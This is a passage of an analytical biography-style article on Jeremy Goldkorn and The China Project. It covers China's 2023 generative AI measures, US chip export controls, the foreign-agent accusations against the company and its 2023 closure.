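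Chinese censors had long relied on lists of forbidden keywords, like those that exasperated bloggers in the Danwei years. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought keywords would be of little use against a program that composes a new answer to every question. Companies would instead have to train their models to be politically cautious, partly by having people rate the answers, but too much caution would make the models boring.

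### What changed in the final version

The CAC published the final measures on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The final text, available in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), clearly differs from the draft, available in Huang, Toner and colleagues' *Translation* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
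| Research | Covers research and development of generative AI products | Exempts work that does not provide a service to the public |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure its accuracy and diversity | Companies must take effective measures to improve both |
| Security assessment | All public services need one before launch | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need one |
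| Banned output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| User profiling | Bans profiling based on what users type | Contains no explicit ban |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | Sets no fine of its own |
| Political content | Must reflect socialist core values | Keeps this demand and adds harm to "the nation's image" to the banned content |

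Almost all the concessions went to developers. The final version kept the political requirements and expanded them slightly. It also kept companies responsible for what their models produced, even when another firm had built the app. Toner had found this rule "appealingly simple" but expected practical difficulties. A new article allows the authorities to use "technical measures", presumably including the Great Firewall, against foreign services that break the rules. Users gained an explicit right to see and copy their personal information, but lost the ban on profiling.

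Schaefer had told Kuo that Chinese regulators like to "fail fast and often". A one-party state can publish an unfinished rule and revise it without a long legislative fight. Daum agreed that the regulators were willing to back down, though he thought they were always dealing with the same problems in new technology, above all content that might cause instability. The final measures support both views, since the CAC relaxed its requirements on accuracy and training data in about three months but kept those on political content.

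Angela Zhang, a law professor, goes further in describing the generative AI measures as lenient. She argues that they do little to protect the Chinese public and serve mainly to signal to industry that the state wants it to grow, and to coordinate the agencies and companies involved. The final text's articles on sharing computing resources and opening public data for training fit this description. Zhang also points out that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict with them. American chip restrictions and the weak economy of 2023 further reduced its incentive to be strict. She expects Chinese firms to gain a short-term advantage over Western rivals, but with the risk that regulation may lag behind the technology until accidents happen.

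The removal of the ban on profiling supports Zhang's case. But her claim is about the generative AI measures and does not apply to the algorithm rules, which let users turn recommendations off. The state was still strict in some respects. By Zhang's account, China was the only country that required a security assessment before a company could launch a generative AI service. The authorities had also told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Companies had considerable freedom in how they built a chatbot but much less in the content it could show the public. Goldkorn described the 2021 draft as censorship plus a good deal of common sense. That description fits the generative AI measures less well, because regulators had weakened several of the sensible parts.

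### AI and prescriptions

That August, Beijing's health commission proposed rules aimed much more at protecting the public. The draft would "strictly prohibit" online medical services from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically without human supervision. *Beijing issues draft rules for AI prescriptions and telemedicine*, an article in The China Project, explained as background that drug companies had bribed doctors and hospitals to prescribe their products, and that many health care organisations needed the income from selling medicines. It is uncertain whether Goldkorn wrote the article, so it is safer to attribute its views to the publication than to him.

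The draft required online doctors to have at least three years of clinical practice and to register under their real names. Clinics would have to keep records of consultations for 15 years, and audio and video for three years. Liang (2023), in *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*, a report for the state-run China Daily, also mentioned bans on supplying medicine before a doctor had prescribed it and on compiling prescription statistics for commercial purposes. Both are aimed at the trade in medicines. The ban on automatic prescriptions probably was too, since a clinic that depended on drug sales could profit from an AI that prescribed unsupervised.

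Censorship plays no obvious part in any of this, though surveillance might. Earlier draft rules proposed to bar AI from making diagnoses. *China proposes ban on telehealth and computer-assisted diagnosis*, an item in the company's morning newsletter, expressed more concern about another clause, which gave regulators access to recordings of every online appointment.

### After 2023

The CAC has enforced the algorithm rules partly through campaigns, a method Goldkorn recognised in the 2021 crackdown. It launched one in April 2022, and DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* lists socialist core values among the campaign's aims. Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 the regulator gave companies three months to fix algorithms that encouraged addiction or trapped users in "information cocoons", where they see only what they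 already like. The rules had banned addictive algorithms since March 2022, so the order suggests that many companies had not complied.

Censorship did not cripple Chinese chatbots, despite fears that it would. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had predicted that it would probably keep them from approaching ChatGPT's level. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model similar to ChatGPT that quickly found users around the world, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts. The relaxed rules on training data may have helped, but R1's success alone doesn't prove that they did.

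Sheehan had expected the separate rules to lead to a general AI law. The State Council included one in its 2024 legislative plan, but the proposal dropped off the 2025 agenda, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). China has kept adding narrower rules instead. The most durable part of the 2022 rules may be the registry in which companies file details of algorithms that could sway public opinion. The generative AI measures and later rules on labelling AI content both use it, according to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy.

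## Technology rivalry with the United States and the closure of The China Project

The American chip restrictions that may have made Beijing gentler with its AI companies were part of a wider decoupling, the deliberate loosening of economic ties between the two countries. China's doctrine for a less open world was "dual circulation". On Sinica in September 2021, Goldkorn explained this as Party-speak for building a more robust home economy that depends less on the outside world. The doctrine is called "dual" because it still includes foreign trade.

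Goldkorn thought it made sense to connect dual circulation with the crackdowns that he, Kaiser Kuo and their guests were debating that day. According to The China Project's transcript, he mentioned the moves against Chinese companies listing on American exchanges, the crackdown on foreigners teaching English online, and a cut in schools' English requirements that the press had reported that week. He then asked, "Is this decoupling? Is this dual circulation?" but didn't answer either question.

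He was right to leave them open, because each measure also had a domestic explanation. The authorities were worried about Didi's data, and the limits on foreign teachers came with a broader campaign against the tutoring industry. Removing English teachers also doesn't make Chinese factories less dependent on foreign parts. Jude Blanchette described dual circulation more narrowly, as a hedge against being cut off from supply chains while China stayed in the world economy. He also suggested a stronger link between the crackdown and the rivalry with the United States. He thought Xi probably saw businesses such as food-delivery apps as a waste of money and talent that could go into technologies important to national security. Blanchette called this a gamble and expected it to take years to learn whether it had damaged innovation.

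### The chip controls

Thirteen months later, on 7 October 2022, the Biden administration gave China good reason to fear for its supply chains by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country. It had previously tried to keep such chips only from the Chinese military, but shell companies bought them on the military's behalf. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from CSIS, the Washington think tank where Blanchette worked, identified four things that China could hardly get without American companies: the best AI chips, the software for designing chips, the machines for making them, and the parts for those machines. The new rules restricted all four. Sellers needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a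 second. The second condition limited the rule to the kind of chips that data centres link together to train large AI models, and exempted those in games consoles. Factories anywhere in the world that relied on American equipment could not make the restricted chips for Chinese designers either. CSIS wrote that Washington was strangling large parts of the Chinese technology industry "with an intent to kill", but that this was "not a policy of decoupling (yet)".

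Goldkorn seems to have taken no clear position on these controls. His publication covered them, but other people wrote the articles. The best known is "New U.S. chip rules could be very bad, for American and Chinese firms", by Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer. Hinrich Foundation's *What we are reading* dates it to 5 October 2022, two days before the announcement, so it could not have assessed the full package. A year later the site still relied on specialists, interviewing Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group for The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls*.

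He came closest to a view in June 2025, in The China Week, a newsletter he had started that year. The *People's Daily* had just published a front-page interview with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecommunications company Huawei. Ren admitted that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones, but said the company made up for this with mathematics and by linking many chips together. In *Huawei isn't going away* (2025), Goldkorn wrote that the "real message" was that Huawei and other Chinese companies "will find ways to compensate for backward chips". This is his paraphrase of Ren, but the title suggests that he believed it. Even so, it is a prediction about Chinese companies, not a judgment on whether the United States should have imposed the controls.

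The prediction holds up fairly well, though it makes the task sound easier than it was. CSIS, a think tank, concluded in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts", which is close to Goldkorn's reading. But Huawei relied on more than mathematics. According to Rhodium Group, it used two obscure Chinese design firms to obtain parts illicitly from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Linking weaker chips together also requires a great many of them. Rhodium cited estimates that Huawei could produce between 200,000 and more than 700,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia, the American market leader, had already shipped over 3.6 million of its Blackwell chips that year. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) recorded that when Washington relaxed its limits on Nvidia's H200 chip, a Chinese trade publication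 advised buying it to relieve short-term shortages while continuing to work on replacing imports.

By October 2025 Goldkorn was more interested in what China could withhold. Beijing had announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and then on lithium batteries. In *China's leverage* (2025), he imagined a team at the Ministry of Commerce looking for other near-monopolies, such as the active ingredients in certain medicines. He wrote that China's leverage used to be access to its markets, and "perhaps in the future it will be access to its factories".

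Within two weeks Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea. The United States paused its latest tariff threats and China delayed the new rare-earth controls. That somewhat supports Goldkorn's guess, since Beijing had a threat worth trading. Goldkorn was unimpressed and considered the outcome a return to the position of a few months before. Goldkorn's *The emperor's new deal and the chairman's new tech plan* (2025) described the two leaders as "a man without a plan and a man with a plan".

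### What outsiders could know about China

Goldkorn said far more about how the rivalry affected what Americans knew and said about China. He discussed Chinese business and technology in a live Sinica interview in New York on 17 July 2019, during the trade war. The remarks quoted in The China Project's *The world according to Jeremy Goldkorn* are about how people talk about the country and include nothing on tariffs or Huawei. He said that European and American media had never covered China well, and that English speakers could learn about every city block in Manhattan but find nothing in English about vast stretches of China.

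He blamed some of this on China specialists. Some of them, especially in the older generation, were used to adjusting reality to avoid offending anyone, while others over-generalised. He wanted to be both truthful about China and sympathetic to it, which he said annoyed a lot of people. He warned that Americans were "in danger of demonizing all Chinese people".

By 2023 he thought that even the existing supply of information was shrinking. One of the last articles in The China Project's list of his work reported that investors, journalists and scholars were finding it harder to learn about China. It asked what this meant for doing business there and drew a comparison with the hijacking of a train in Shandong in 1923. His company had a commercial stake in the subject. It had just launched Edge, a database of Chinese corporate records, and charged $1,000 per person per year for it, according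 to China Briefing's *The China Project Media Company Announces Closure*. Such a product becomes more valuable as information becomes scarcer. That does not make Goldkorn wrong, but it was a convenient thing for his company to believe. (The same list gives him as the writer of the report on Beijing's draft rules for AI prescriptions, so the article is probably his after all.)

### Accusations from both countries

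In 2022 people in both China and the United States accused the company of secretly working for the other country. The Chinese accusations came first, after an article about Chinese social media comments on Ukraine angered nationalists. The state-run *Global Times* called SupChina a "West-backed anti-China organization". According to Goldkorn, the CAC, the regulator behind the algorithm rules, alleged that the financier George Soros and the US-government-funded National Endowment for Democracy were paying SupChina to destabilise China. Beijing had already blocked the site in July 2018.

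The American accusation came from Shannon Van Sant, who had been SupChina's business editor for about two months in 2020. On 21 October 2022 her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit firm, sent a complaint to the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. They claimed a "reasonable belief" that the company, by then called The China Project, was acting as an agent of a foreign power. The Foreign Agents Registration Act allows such agents to operate but requires them to register and file burdensome reports. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, both Republicans, took up the case and said that "at a minimum" people acting for a hostile government should have to register. The story became public on 30 October, when Ben Smith (2022) described the complaint in *A former employee’s complaint prompts Republican calls to investigate The China Project*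 for the news site Semafor.

Van Sant swore in an 11-page declaration that she had clashed with her editors when she wanted to write more about human rights abuses. She said that Anla Cheng, the founder and then chief executive, told her to promote a book by Peter Walker, an American consultant whom Chinese state media liked. On 15 June 2020, she said, Cheng passed on a tip from an official science association in Beijing that the United States was wrongly investigating a Chinese scientist, and told the staff, "We have to protect him." The company fired Van Sant that day. In her complaint, she also cited an investor, Clarence Kwan, who had been a director of a Chinese association for overseas Chinese. It later became part of an organisation tied to the United Front, the Party's system for winning influence outside its own ranks.

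Goldkorn replied the same day in The China Project's *A response to baseless allegations* (2022). He said the company had hired Van Sant to cover business and had other reporters on human rights, but had let her write about human rights anyway. He said it had fired her for poor performance. Cheng had told the two of them in an email that they did not have to publish an interview with Walker, and they never did. The site had reported on wrongful investigations of Chinese scientists since it began. Kwan said his title was honorary and unpaid, and that he left before the association's merger. Goldkorn also pointed to the site's long record of criticising Beijing and to the block. He added that China had blocked his previous website, Danwei, in 2007, though the date usually given is 2009. He wrote that no investor or executive had ever tried to direct his coverage for political purposes.

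He attributed the complaint to revenge and racism, noting that the founder and half the staff were ethnically Asian. Nobody can verify those motives from the documents, but his case didn't depend on them.

The emails support part of each side's account. Cheng did press her editors to give Walker coverage, as Van Sant said, but her stated reason was that he might bring in donors, members and readers. An editor could reasonably object to that, but it does not show that she took orders from Beijing. Ben Smith found no strong evidence in the declaration that the Chinese government had any role in the company, and noted that Van Sant did not claim it had. James Palmer, an editor at *Foreign Policy* who had criticised the site's human rights coverage, agreed that there was no evidence for the "foreign agent" charge, though he thought Cheng was trying to buy her way "into the system's good graces".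 Whether the company was too soft on China was open to debate, but the legal accusation was weak. The block and the *Global Times* attack make it even less likely that Beijing controlled the company, though they do not rule out milder influence from people with business interests in China.

### Why the company closed

On 6 November 2023 the company announced its closure in The China Project's *Some sad news*, which Goldkorn, Kuo, Cheng and the chief executive, Bob Guterma, all signed. They wrote that the accusations in both countries had brought "enormous legal costs" and, far worse, had made it harder to attract investors, advertisers and sponsors. Subscriptions were growing but did not yet cover the company's costs, and that week it had learned that funding it was counting on would not come through. The company had just held its most successful conference and launched Edge.

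*‘The China Project’ media shuts, blaming ‘politically-motivated attacks’* (Hale, 2023) gives the political explanation in its headline. The signatories were more careful in the letter itself, where they called the media business precarious and wrote that the attacks put the company "in an even worse situation". They did not name the lost funder, explain why the money fell through or give a figure for the legal costs. Their statement that they were "not prepared to compromise our values for funding" hints that someone's money came with conditions, but they did not say whose.

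The order of events suggests that the company's money shortage began before Van Sant's complaint. By the time Semafor published its story, nine days after her lawyers sent the complaint, the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission already indicated that it was running out of cash. Advertising had fallen, and the company had turned to crowdfunding earlier in the year. It had also grown from a newsletter into a larger business with more staff to pay, according to BusinessLive (2023).

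Politics may still have contributed to the earlier losses. Beijing had cut off the site's readers in China in 2018 and attacked it publicly in 2022, and sponsors may well have avoided a company that members of Congress had accused of working for the Communist Party. Most likely, The China Project had the usual money problems of an online publication, and the accusations made a rescue much harder. Without knowing why the last funder withdrew, we can't say whether the company would have survived in a calmer political climate.

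### Commentary since 2023

A month after the closure, Goldkorn gave an interview to the German publisher Table.Media, which quoted him in its headline, *‘The atmosphere in the USA is reflexively anti-China’* (2023). Kuo revived Sinica on 15 February 2024 with Goldkorn as the first guest. According to Sinica Podcast's *Sinica comes roaring back in the Year of the Dragon*, they discussed why China's years of liberalisation had ended and how living there had changed their politics. Goldkorn would not be a regular host again, and Kuo wrote in Sinica Podcast's *And I’m back! Miss me?* that his friend was considering life beyond China-focused media.

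Goldkorn continued to cover China. He worked as an editor at ChinaFile, where he edited pieces including one by a Chinese professor who had gone to a Trump rally, and he started The China Week. He also co-hosts the podcast Rhyming Chaos with Maria Repnikova.

He felt better about American attitudes in early 2025. A threatened ban on TikTok had sent many young American users to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, where they saw a China that did not match what they had heard at home. Then DeepSeek released R1. In Sinica Podcast's *Is the U.S. Experiencing a Narrative Shift on China?*, Goldkorn suggested that American opinion might be at a turning point. According to Sinica Podcast's *Transcript*, Kuo said at the start that neither of them was equipped to discuss DeepSeek's technical details, including questions about its reported $5.6 million training cost, and they kept to how people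 perceived it. Goldkorn had been less cautious a few days earlier in *Chinese AI is coming* (2025), which had a heading saying that DeepSeek "does AI on the cheap".

When the two talked again that November, they titled their Sinica Podcast episode *We Were Right*. A Chicago Council poll had found that support for containing China had fallen markedly, so they could reasonably claim to have noticed the change early. But they now thought the biggest cause was the disorder of American politics, which makes DeepSeek and TikTok less important than they had seemed in February. They also worried that opinion could swing too far the other way and produce "China fanboys".

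In his June 2025 newsletter, Goldkorn admired Huawei's persistence but also warned about electric cars. He wrote that new industries in China, from web portals in the 1990s to bike-sharing, often attract too much investment, and then most of the companies fail and a few make money. He was at least as critical of the United States, and called it a "sad contrast" that Ren was promoting basic research while Trump and Elon Musk were cutting billions of dollars from it. After a Party meeting that October, he saw "geopolitical swagger" in Beijing, but in The China Week's *China's plan for the next five years* he expected slow, steady gains in influence rather than anything dramatic.

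Technology then became a smaller part of Goldkorn's work. Between December 2025 and early April 2026, The China Week led with Trump's national security strategy, a Chinese-American comedian, Venezuela after the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, and China's relations with Iran.
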